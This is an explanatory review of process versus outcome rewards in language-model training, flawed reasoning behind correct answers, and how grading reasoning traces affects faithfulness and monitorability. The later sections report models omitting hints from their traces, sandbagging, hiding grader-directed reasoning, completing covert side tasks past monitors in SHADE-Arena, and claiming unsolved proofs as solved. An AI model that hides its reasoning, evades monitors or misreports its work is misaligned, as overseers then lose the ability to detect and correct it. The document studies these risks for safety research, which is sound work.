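VPPO's gains averaged 1.4 to 1.9 points, but the 8-billion-parameter model was slightly less accurate with VPPO than with GRPO on two of the eight benchmarks. When the policies had 128 attempts at each AIME problem, VPPO led GRPO by 2.5 to 6.6 points. VPPO's extra work added about 10% to the time per round.

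In the same experiments, mixing the average PRM score into the answer reward did worse than GRPO for all three models, by 1.4 to 3.1 points. So avoiding the sum isn't enough to make step scores helpful.

### Tasks with clearer steps

Steps are easier to define when they are actions, such as a search or a call to another program. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, trained a system that searches for information before answering, with separate rewards for its search queries, the evidence it extracts and its answers. They report better results on five benchmarks than Search-R1, which was trained on outcomes. Their system used 5,000 training examples and Search-R1 used 90,000, but each of their examples contains more feedback, so the two counts aren't directly comparable as measures of supervision.

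*Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) rewards a medical system both for its conclusion and for calling the right specialist agents. In one setting, outcome-only training reduced the accuracy of these calls from 10.5% to 8.2%, while the combined reward raised it to 45.5%. But the combined reward gave more accurate conclusions than outcome-only training in only four of the six settings.

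### A ten-point gap on a very small model

The largest recent advantage for step rewards comes from *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, a July 2026 comparison using Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K and GRPO. A program compared the calculations in each step with those in the reference solution, and the process reward was the share that matched. The model therefore had no PRM to hack, and solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference lost points.

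| Weight of process reward | Weight of outcome reward | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% |

Process reward alone was almost 10 points better than outcome reward alone. It also used more information, because the program had every intermediate result in a human-written solution, and the last of those results is usually the answer. A valid solution that used different steps could lose points.

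Each figure comes from a single training run. A 10% share of process reward lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, while larger shares raised it. The paper suggests that the two signals conflicted, but random variation between runs could also have caused the drop. It might also account for part of the 10-point gap.

The paper's abstract also says that process reward makes reasoning more valid, but the results for process reward alone contradict this. On 45 test problems, the traces were valid 22% of the time after process-only training, 40% after outcome-only training and 60% with the 90–10 mixture. The process-only policy also deviated most from the reference length, despite the penalty. The numbers in its traces often matched the reference solution, but the reasoning around them repeated steps and sometimes contradicted itself.

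## Does rewarding only the answer leave bad reasoning in place?

Rewarding only answers makes sound reasoning more common, but it leaves a lot of faulty reasoning in place. A sound reasoning trace is more likely than a faulty one to reach the right answer, so it gets more reward on average. But a faulty trace that reaches the right answer gets as much reward as a sound one.

How often correct answers come with flawed reasoning depends on the problems and the model. Uesato and colleagues found reasoning errors in at most about 20% of correctly answered school problems. In a 2025 audit of a small model trained only on answer rewards, human reviewers found flaws in 38% of the solutions with correct answers, mostly to competition problems.

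### Measuring sound reasoning

A common measure of a model's ability is Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts at a problem reaches the right answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, introduced a stricter version called CoT-Pass@K. It counts an attempt only if the answer is right and the trace is accurate and complete. If D of G sampled attempts meet both conditions,

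CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) ÷ C(G, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n.

Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem. Four reach the right answer, but only one of those has a sound trace. Pass@2 is 67% and CoT-Pass@2 is 20%. The share of right answers with a sound trace is 25%, whatever the value of K. CoT-Pass@K is useful for judging whether a model can find a sound solution given enough attempts, while the share indicates how far to trust the reasoning behind a right answer.

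Both measures need someone or something to judge the traces. Wen and colleagues used a model grader, while other researchers have had people audit solutions that reached the right answer or grade complete proofs.

### Why answer rewards favour sound reasoning

When answer-trained models and their base models (the same models before reinforcement learning) both get many attempts, the base models often catch up on Pass@K. Some researchers concluded that answer-only training just makes a model more likely to write solutions it could already find. Wen and colleagues argue in response that many of the base model's extra successes are right answers with faulty reasoning, which Pass@K counts the same as sound solutions.

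Their theory rests on one main assumption, that sound traces reach the right answer more often than faulty ones. Call these two success rates α and β, and let p be the share of traces that are sound. With GRPO and a large group of solutions, the average advantages are

sound traces: (1 − p)(α − β) ÷ σ

faulty traces: −p(α − β) ÷ σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is larger than β, the first is positive and the second negative, so training makes sound traces more likely on average.

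Suppose a group has 100 solutions. Twenty have sound traces, and 18 of those reach the right answer. The other 80 have faulty traces, and 8 of those reach the right answer. The average advantage is +1.46 for a sound trace and −0.36 for a faulty one. But each of the 8 solutions with a faulty trace and a right answer gets +1.69, the same as each of the 18 sound ones with right answers.

Rewarding only the answer does less to encourage sound reasoning as the answers improve. Suppose that, later in training, 60 of the 100 traces are sound and all reach the right answer, while 38 of the 40 faulty ones reach it too. The model now gets 98% of answers right, although two-fifths of its traces are still faulty. In groups of 16, about 72% of groups would contain no wrong answer, and those groups would give GRPO no training signal.

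Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail. Training can reinforce a mistaken habit that happens to produce right answers. Their theorem also covers only the training problems, so it doesn't guarantee sounder reasoning on new ones.

### What happens during training

Wen and colleagues tested the theory by comparing Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on final answers. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the trained model scored higher on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. On two easier sets of problems, the difference was much less clear.

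They also repeated the training themselves and checked traces along the way. The share of right answers with sound traces began rising almost immediately and kept rising slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. One would expect this once nearly every answer earns the reward.

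The trained model's reasoning improved on competition mathematics, but the model showed no improvement on Minerva, the one test outside pure mathematics. Minerva has many physics problems and free-form answers. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model did not improve there because its training data contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

### Can a small model check the traces?

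These findings depend on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that judged traces from models four times its size. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each trace and reported separate results for traces accepted by at least one, most and all of the checks. They also reviewed its verdicts by hand on some of the hardest problems. They acknowledge that it makes mistakes, and repeated checks won't catch an error that the grader always misses.

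Grading errors can also favour the trained model simply because it gets more right answers. Suppose neither model reasons soundly in any attempt at a problem, and the grader wrongly accepts 5% of faulty traces. If the base model reaches the right answer in 5 of its 1,024 attempts, the grader has a 23% chance of accepting at least one of them. If the trained model reaches it in 400, that chance is almost 100%. CoT-Pass@1,024 would then show a large difference between the models even though neither reasoned soundly.

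Requiring every check to accept a trace reduces this problem, and the trained model still scored highly under that rule. So grading errors probably don't explain the whole difference, but they make its size uncertain.

Process reward models (PRMs), which are built to grade steps, also miss many solutions with faulty reasoning but right answers. Zhang and colleagues tested 11 open PRMs on such solutions from ProcessBench. Only their own two, released by the Qwen team, located the wrong step more than half the time on average, and the better one did so 58% of the time.

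### Right answers from nowhere

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how models reach right answers through faulty reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base by rewarding only its final answers, then had it write four solutions to each of 170 problems from MATH and three sets of competition problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of common flaws. Four annotators with advanced training in mathematics then judged the solutions and categorized those that had right answers but flawed reasoning.

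| Type of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then claims the rule holds for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Derives x = −827, then writes the correct x = 73 in the next line | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes the triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
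| Irrelevant error | Finds −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these flaws are more serious than others. A missing check that x isn't zero may take one line to fix, but a miracle step, where the right result suddenly appears without a valid derivation, leaves out the reasoning altogether.

Mang and colleagues suspected that the model already knew some of the answers. When they made it answer without any working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time.

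The figure was 83% for problems with miracle steps and 63% for problems with other flaws. This suggests the model memorized some answers during earlier training, though Mang and colleagues stress that the finding is only a correlation. Memorized answers would also weaken the mechanism Wen and colleagues describe. If a model has memorized the answer, a faulty trace reaches it almost as often as a sound one, so α and β are nearly equal.

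Larger models had the same problem. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions where the small model's correct answers all had flawed reasoning, and people checked one solution from each of four leading models of 2025.

| Model | Right answers | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 (42%) |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 (48%) |

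In one question, the task is to count the pairs of positive numbers that satisfy an equation. Claude found the right pair by trial, tried a few others that failed, and declared that there were no more. The researchers chose questions where such shortcuts were likely, so the rates on ordinary questions are probably lower. The figure for o4-mini may also be too high, because the model showed so little working that annotators had trouble judging its reasoning.

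### Rewarding a trace against a rubric

To discourage these flaws, Mang and colleagues replaced the answer reward with a score for the whole trace. Gemini wrote a 10-point rubric for each training problem. Under their example rubric for proving that a shape is a square, a student who shows only that the four sides are equal can't get full marks, because the shape could be a rhombus.

Gemini then scored sample solutions against the rubrics. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter grader to reproduce those scores, using the same kind of reward as for DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier.

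This grader supplied the reward for training a new copy of the small model. In tests on solutions with right answers, 98.2% of those it scored 0 were flawed, but so were 17.6% of those it scored 10. The model could therefore still earn full marks with some kinds of faulty reasoning.

On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% with answer reward (about 8 of 30 problems) to 62.6% with rubric reward (about 19). Mang and colleagues report that miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, while irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118. They attribute the additional errors to longer, more detailed solutions, which give the model more chances to make small mistakes.

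### Checking the improvement independently

Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the solutions that trained the grader, and then judged whether the final traces were sound. If it consistently overlooks some kind of flaw, the policy could learn to write traces with that flaw, and the final check would miss it. The count of miracle steps also leaves out solutions to which Gemini gave a perfect rubric score. The researchers excluded them because the rubric reward can't correct flaws that Gemini doesn't penalize, but those are the flaws it is most important to count in an independent check.

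The annotators' verdicts are a better test, although the annotators could consult language models while judging. The paper uses the verdicts to check Gemini's reliability, but they also allow a direct comparison of the two training methods.

| Solutions with right answers | Answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, according to annotators | 251 | 304 |
| Flawed, according to annotators | 152 | 153 |
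| Share flawed, according to annotators | 37.7% | 33.5% |
| Share flawed, according to Gemini | 45.9% | 44.6% |

By this count, rubric reward produced more sound solutions but no fewer flawed ones, so the share with flaws fell by only about 4 percentage points. Gemini was stricter than the annotators, rejecting about a sixth of the solutions they considered sound, but it was about equally strict with both models. This sample therefore shows no sign that Gemini favoured the rubric-trained model.

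The large gain on AIME and the small change here can both be real, because finding one sound solution in 1,024 attempts is much easier than reasoning soundly every time, and the rubric-trained model also reached more right answers. But no fully independent grader checked the AIME solutions, so the human labels are the safer guide to how much the reasoning improved.

Counting flawed solutions can also hide an improvement. In one problem, each round reflects a point, moves it up by 2 and reflects it again. The problem gives the point's position after six rounds and asks where it started. The answer-trained model counted each step as a full round, so it reversed two rounds instead of six. It still got the right answer, because every two rounds return the point to where it was.

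The rubric-trained model found that pattern and proved it, then made a small mistake while checking its answer. Both solutions count as flawed, but only the rubric-trained model's solution shows an understanding of the problem.

### Proofs

Proofs are a harder test because a correct conclusion gets little credit without a valid argument. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Each model tried every problem four times, and two experts graded each solution out of 7.

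The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 out of 42. It came out after the problems were public, as did two of the other three models that scored above 5%. The original DeepSeek-R1, known for its answer-only rewards, averaged 2.0. Yet the models nearly always claimed to have solved the problem. They often left steps unjustified, dismissed crucial steps as trivial, or relied on patterns they had checked only for small numbers.

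Some mistakes seemed to come from answer rewards. In one problem, the model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number met the condition, then gave only 2 as its boxed answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a single boxed answer. But their study doesn't compare different rewards, and its problems are much harder than those in answer-only competitions, so a low score may mean that a model couldn't find a solution, not that it had learned to reason badly.

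Models have improved since then. On the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4 scored 95%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 47%, according to the website Enterprise DNA, which reported results from MathArena, an evaluation project at ETH Zurich. A jury of three models graded the proofs.

The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). A different model audited each proof, and three past medallists reviewed the audits. A proof earned 7 points if it was complete and nothing if an essential step was missing. The weaker models in that test never solved Problem 3.

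These results show that current models can write valid proofs, but not that they learned to do so from answer-only training. Developers can also reward the proofs themselves, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeekMath-V2.

Grading by models has improved too, but it still isn't a safe substitute for experts. In 2025, Petrov and colleagues found that o3-mini and Claude 3.7 gave some models scores up to about 20 times as high as the experts did. o4-mini came closer to the experts' scores but favoured solutions from OpenAI, its developer.

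*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that scored 30 out of 42 from official graders at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. The system's internal verifier and a separate jury of models both wrongly credited its proofs of Problems 3 and 6, which the official graders gave only one point each.

### When the reasons matter

A faulty method that works on one problem can fail on the next, so it matters even to someone who only needs a reliable total for an invoice. The answer-trained model's way of reversing the moving point would give a wrong answer for a process that didn't repeat every two rounds. Answer reward can correct such a method only if the training problems include cases where it fails.

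In a proof, the reasoning is the product. A mathematician who receives a true theorem with an invalid argument still has to prove it.

Someone may eventually be able to check whether a diagnosis is right, but a doctor has to act before then. The reasons for the diagnosis show which findings it depends on, and so what should change if a test result turns out to be wrong.

When a model gives advice, there may be no right answer to check. Yang and colleagues point out that open-ended tasks can have several good outcomes, depending on context, personal preferences or long-term consequences. Someone deciding whether to change careers needs to see the assumptions about their savings and tolerance for risk behind the advice. If a false assumption happens to lead to a sensible recommendation, rewarding only the recommendation would reinforce that assumption, which could lead to bad advice for the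 next person.

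## Does grading a reasoning trace make it less honest?

Whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on how the model found it. But people also read reasoning traces to learn why a model did something, such as whether it cheated on a test, and a trace is useful for that only if it reflects what determined the model's behaviour. Early supporters of process reward expected it to make models easier to understand. Researchers now worry that it could do the opposite, and OpenAI and Anthropic both try to avoid grading their models' traces.

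### The safety case for grading steps

Ought, OpenAI, and Uesato and colleagues all presented process reward as a safety measure. They argue that a model rewarded for steps people understand will tend to reason in ways people understand, while a model rewarded for results may learn an obscure strategy if that is the easiest way to get a good result. Lightman and colleagues thought process reward also improved performance, and they called this a "negative alignment tax".

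Process reward can also remove a reason to tamper with results, provided each action's reward depends only on an evaluation of that action. A system rewarded for outcomes could manipulate its users' preferences or, in the extreme case, take control of the process that scores it.

The alternative is to look for tampering and penalize it, but that works only when people can detect it. Uesato and colleagues warn that penalties may fix the most noticeable cases without removing the cause.

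Many training methods that use step scores don't meet the condition in this argument. *DeepSeekMath*'s rule credits each step with the scores of all later steps. Suppose the third step of a ten-step solution includes a remark that makes a model grader more lenient, raising each of the seven later steps' scores by 0.1. The third step then gains 0.7 in credit, so training reinforces the remark. Step scores based on rollouts depend on outcomes by design, so they don't remove the incentive either.

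### What a grader can't read

A language model computes with large arrays of numbers called activations, and a grader reads only the text this computation produces. Uesato and colleagues cautioned that most of a model's reasoning happens in its activations, so the trace doesn't necessarily represent it. They thought this mattered most where a model might deceive. A reward for good steps can therefore improve the text without changing the computation behind the answer.

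Penalizing undesirable reasoning can also teach a model to leave that reasoning out of its trace while continuing the behaviour. Levy and colleagues found that people do little better than chance at working out which steps influenced which, so they can't easily spot the mismatch by reading the trace.

The caution applies less to systems made of strictly separate modules, which is close to what Ought proposed for literature reviews. If the module that discards weak studies receives only a written list from the previous module, it can use only what is in that list. A single model writing a long trace isn't limited to what it has written, because its activations also carry information.

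Faithfulness is how far a reasoning trace reflects what actually determined the model's answer. Monitorability is how well a reader can use the trace to predict something about the model's behaviour. This reader, called a monitor, is usually another language model.

A trace can be monitorable without being completely faithful. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace is incomplete, but a monitor that knows this fact can still follow it. OpenAI aims for monitorability because complete faithfulness is stricter than monitoring requires and may be impossible to measure.

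### Planting a hint

Researchers can test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with an added hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A. If the model switches from C to A, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful trace should mention the hint. If the trace gives only arguments for A on its merits, it leaves out the likely reason for the switch.

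In a well-known test of this kind, Chen and colleagues (2025) found disclosure rates as low as 25% for Claude and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, according to *Lie to Me* (2026), a later study of the same question. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports another hint test, in which DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. The two results for DeepSeek-R1 aren't directly comparable because the tests differ, but in both the trace often omits the cue.

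These tests have to allow for chance, because a model may change its answer between two attempts anyway. In OpenAI's version, the model answers each question 30 times without the hint and 30 times with it. The estimated effect of the hint is

effect = p₁ − p₀,

where p₁ is the share of hinted attempts that give the suggested answer and p₀ is the share of unhinted attempts that do. Suppose the model gives the suggested answer 18 times out of 30 with the hint and 6 times out of 30 without it. The effect is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the hint accounts for about 12 of the 18 answers. Even a perfectly candid model would have no reason to cite the hint in the other six.

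Ignoring chance can make monitorability seem to fall when it hasn't. Guan and colleagues describe a test for sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) in which the score appeared to drop late in a training run. By then the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, and the test was scoring traces from ordinary mistakes.

The researchers corrected this by using 60% of each question's samples to check that the intervention had an effect and the rest to score the traces. From about step 600, too few questions passed this check for a reliable score.

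Answer-only training doesn't seem to make models less candid about hints. *Lie to Me* reports that Chen and colleagues got only modest improvements in faithfulness from outcome-based reinforcement learning, and that these then levelled off. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) similarly reports that monitorability rose at first and then changed little in two of the company's large training runs.

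OpenAI's explanation is that this training favours whatever text helps the model reach a high-reward answer. That could also explain why the improvement stops. Training encourages the model to write out a long calculation because doing so helps it reach the answer. But the model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" without writing any working, so mentioning the hint doesn't increase the reward.

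Chua and Evans also found evidence that reward models make responses less faithful. They suggest this may help explain why models without reasoning training disclose so little. The result supports the worry about grading text, but it concerns reward models in general, not PRMs used to find mathematical errors.

### When the trace affects the answer

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a model's answer depends on what its trace contains, whereas planted hints show whether the trace leaves something out. In solutions that had reached the right answer, they made one step wrong, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model could ignore the error, openly correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer.

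The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model.

| Problems | Original accuracy | Ignored the error | Corrected it | Followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The model followed the error more often on datasets that were harder for it. On GSM8K, it could usually reach the answer without relying on the altered step.

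The split between ignoring and correcting an error is unreliable. Among continuations that didn't follow the error, the share labelled as ignoring it ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the model grader's instructions. The last column is more reliable, since two annotators who checked 500 continuations agreed every time on whether the model had followed the error.

The researchers had altered numbers or operations in GSM8K and made verbal changes in the other two sets, so the kind of error might explain the difference. To check, they tested verbal errors on GSM8K, where the model followed 6.5% of them, and numerical errors on multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, where it followed 64.5%.

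Jia and Mu attribute nearly all the variation they could explain to task difficulty. But the model followed at most about 24% of the verbal errors on that same arithmetic task, so the kind of error seems to matter too.

They conclude that monitoring has a structural problem. On easy tasks, the model's answer doesn't depend on its written reasoning, so a monitor learns nothing useful from the trace. On hard tasks, errors spread before a monitor can intervene.

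The second half of this argument seems too pessimistic. If a monitor reads the trace before the model acts, there is still time to intervene, and the trace is more informative when the model depends on it. The experiment also can't show whether a trace is complete, because a model could follow every written step and still leave out a hint.

Anthropic makes a more limited claim in its April 2026 alignment risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners. The company has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete and accurate account of its reasoning. But if a topic doesn't appear legibly in the trace, Anthropic expects that the model isn't working through it in a long series of steps.

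The model solved mathematics problems equally well when a paraphrase replaced its reasoning, which suggests that the original wording contained no hidden code. But some misbehaviour, such as subtle sandbagging, may need little step-by-step reasoning, so a monitor could still miss it.

### Accidental grading at Anthropic

The same document disclosed a technical error that let reward code read traces in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a training task). The affected episodes covered operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

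Reward code that can read a trace doesn't necessarily use it. For example, a program that checks a spreadsheet may check only the finished file. But in some cases the code included preference models, which score text by how likely people are to prefer it. Anthropic therefore accepts that the error put some pressure on the traces, but doesn't know whether this significantly affected the model's reasoning.

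Anthropic's tests gave mixed results. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of attempts with long traces, whereas earlier models almost never had. On a similar private test, it did slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus, depending on the setting. Anthropic concluded that the model may control the content of its traces somewhat better than Opus 4.6 does, but that the ability is still weak.

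Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes its reasoning text as generally legible and predictive of its actions. It also reports a small number of training episodes in which the model's activations showed reasoning about how a grader would score the work, but the trace contained none of that reasoning. These findings describe the finished model or its training as a whole, so they can't show how much the accidental grading contributed.

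Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, counts two earlier incidents in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought). A separate error had exposed traces to grading in under 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's traces had also been open to grading, apparently because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid it.

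Redwood suggests that someone could have caught the larger error by reading 100 random examples of what the reward code received. If 8% of examples contain a trace, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. The same sample would have less than a 1% chance of including a trace from the smaller error.

Another check is to alter a trace, leave the rest of the attempt unchanged, and see whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that building a process to catch most such errors would take a couple of person-weeks, though it says it is speculating about how Anthropic works.

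According to a summary on Webull, an investment platform, Anthropic has since estimated that reasoning traces leaked into reward calculations in at least 2.7% of episodes for two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The summary says new controls aim to bring the share below 0.1%.

### Accidental grading at OpenAI

Redwood had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake. OpenAI then built a system to detect graded traces, scanned its past training runs and found that it had made the mistake too. It shared a draft of its investigation with Redwood, which published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

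According to the review, graders had access to traces during part of the training of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI had used the affected grader on 1.5% of trajectories, which are complete attempts including the trace. OpenAI looked for damage in several ways:

- It compared the scores graders gave with and without access to the trace, and found no easily measured difference.
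- It tracked its monitorability score through the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant.
- It retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the score was unaffected. It didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- It ran experiments that graded traces on purpose. The amounts of training it tried didn't change the properties it examined, such as how confident the traces sounded. All but one experiment had more affected samples than any of the released models.

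The monitorability score summarizes how well a monitor can detect particular behaviour across 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. Some evaluations plant hints, as in the tests above. Others use problems with only a few possible solution methods, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used. In others, the monitor has to predict something measurable about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

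The basic score is the rate at which the monitor detects the behaviour when it is present, multiplied by the rate at which it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. Rates of 80% and 90% give a score of 0.72. A monitor that raises an alarm every time scores zero.

OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely to have had a substantial effect. Redwood Research mostly agreed, judging that the evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the models. The tests rule out a large, easily measured effect, and Redwood found no major problem with the monitorability measure.

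### Rare content and small effects

Redwood's main reservation is that these tests could miss a change in something models rarely write. In its hypothetical example, a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected traces, and the grader lowers the reward only in those cases. That would be 1.5% × 0.1% of trajectories, or 15 in every million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.) The model might learn to stop mentioning this desire while the rest of its traces stayed the same, and the monitorability score would barely change.

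OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought this example was unlikely but couldn't share why. Redwood estimates a chance of about 3% that the grading suppressed concerning content of this kind.

Two graders with slightly different instructions sometimes disagree even when neither can read the reasoning trace. Redwood therefore thinks that access to the trace could change 1% of scores without OpenAI noticing. Modern training runs are so large that even an effect this small is hard to dismiss.

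Redwood guesses that the whole run involved ten trillion tokens. If so, 1% of the 1.5% would still be 1.5 billion tokens, which could be more training than in almost any published experiment on how quickly grading damages monitorability. OpenAI treats the true size of the run as commercially sensitive.

The deliberate experiments only partly answer this question. Redwood finds them convincing for the properties OpenAI examined, but traces may stop mentioning rare, undesirable goals faster or slower than their tone changes. Redwood would like OpenAI to test for that directly.

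In Redwood's hypothetical case, a trace would probably still show the model planning a harmful action, but researchers would lose earlier evidence about the model's goals. They might then miss a problem in the current model and pass it on, because OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones.

Redwood's conclusion also depends on trusting OpenAI. OpenAI added important information after Redwood asked for it, but some claims still rest on evidence it hasn't published. Redwood says in its review that the post wouldn't convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of selecting its evidence to reassure people.

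### What developers allow

OpenAI's stated policy, which Guan and colleagues describe as an aim, is to avoid strong optimization pressure on traces. This wording allows weak pressure. They also say OpenAI will report monitorability results for new reasoning models for as long as monitoring is an important part of its safety strategy. OpenAI has added such results to the published reports for o3, GPT-5 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking.

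Anthropic's policy is similar. In a December 2025 addition to the report on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) said it had continued not to train on the model's chain of thought. In its 2026 risk update, the company says it doesn't train against monitors that read traces or activations, with two exceptions. One is the technical error. The other is that Mythos Preview learned to imitate transcripts from older models, and filters with access to traces helped select some of those transcripts.

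A developer can stop grading reasoning traces and still have a model whose reasoning reflects earlier grading, because a model trained to imitate earlier models can inherit the effects of that grading. Anthropic says the chain of imitated models goes back to some that did have an incentive to keep harmful content out of their traces.

DeepSeek-R1's training did not follow this rule, since its rewards for keeping to one language and for harmlessness both depended on the trace. Keeping to one language presumably makes the trace easier to monitor. Penalizing harmful content is riskier, because the model could learn to leave out the harmful plans that a monitor is meant to catch.

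### Correct steps or informative traces

The accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI are weak evidence about deliberate process reward, because they involved a small share of training and the graders may mostly have ignored the traces. In process reward, the grader can read every step of every trace, and its scores are the reward. The experiments that trained policies on PRM scores measured accuracy but not monitorability, so the effect of heavy step grading on honesty remains largely untested.

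Grading for correctness can remove useful evidence even without deception. The miracle steps that Mang and colleagues described leave a gap in the argument, but the gap is also a sign that the model may have remembered the answer.

Penalizing a gap in the reasoning encourages the model to fill it. If the model then uses the added derivation to work out its answer, the trace becomes sounder and more faithful. If it still recalls the answer from memory and writes the derivation to match, the trace becomes sounder but less faithful. The grader would give both traces the same score.

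The type of grader affects which risk is greater. Rollouts score a step by the final answers it leads to, regardless of how it reads, so they should put less pressure on the model to write steps that look right. But they tie the reward to outcomes, which is the incentive Uesato and colleagues wanted to remove. A grader that judges each step on its own avoids that incentive but rewards text that looks right to the grader.

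Some step rewards also shorten traces, which leaves a monitor less to read. Cheng and colleagues saw policies write one step or none because that avoided a low score. OpenAI found that models that reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and lists limits on reasoning length among the pressures that could make models harder to monitor.

One compromise is to leave the trace ungraded and grade a separate written solution. DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward worked this way, scoring only the final summary. Step grading could do the same if the model reasoned freely and then wrote a solution, and an annotator or PRM checked every line of that solution. A student would get an explanation that had been rewarded for its correctness, and a monitor could still read the ungraded trace.

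The written solution might not describe how the model found the answer, but that is harmless if readers treat the solution as an argument rather than a record. Grading outputs can still affect the trace, and Redwood Research thinks this could plausibly matter more than the accidental grading did.

A developer might instead grade steps only in mathematics, where hidden motives are less of a concern, and leave traces ungraded when the model acts in the world. But training in one area can change behaviour in another. Anthropic warns that supervising traces could distort safety tests even when the training tasks look quite different from the tests.

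Developers can also question the model after it answers. OpenAI kept the original trace in the model's context and asked follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" A monitor detected behaviour more easily when it could also read the model's reasoning about these questions, especially if the model had reasoned only briefly at first. Seeing only the follow-up answers helped less, so the follow-up reasoning contained information the model didn't tell the user.

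These results are preliminary, but the method has the practical advantage of needing extra computing only for cases that call for a closer look. OpenAI is comparing it with a similar approach it calls confessions, in which the model reports on its own conduct.

Training can reward a model's output for admitting a fault without grading the reasoning trace. DeepSeekMath-V2's policy earned a higher reward for acknowledging a flaw in its proof than for claiming the proof was perfect. Anthropic used some training tasks that begin after the model has apparently done something wrong, and trained it to admit this and avoid making things worse. Those tasks did not reward finishing the job, since such a reward could have encouraged the model to misbehave more covertly. As with any output grading, the reward covers only what the grader can check.

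Developers may also have to give up some performance to keep traces informative. OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could roughly match a larger one reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor. The smaller model needed more computing time per answer or was slightly less capable. OpenAI calls this tradeoff a "monitorability tax" and expects that developers may have to accept it as they use models for higher-stakes work.
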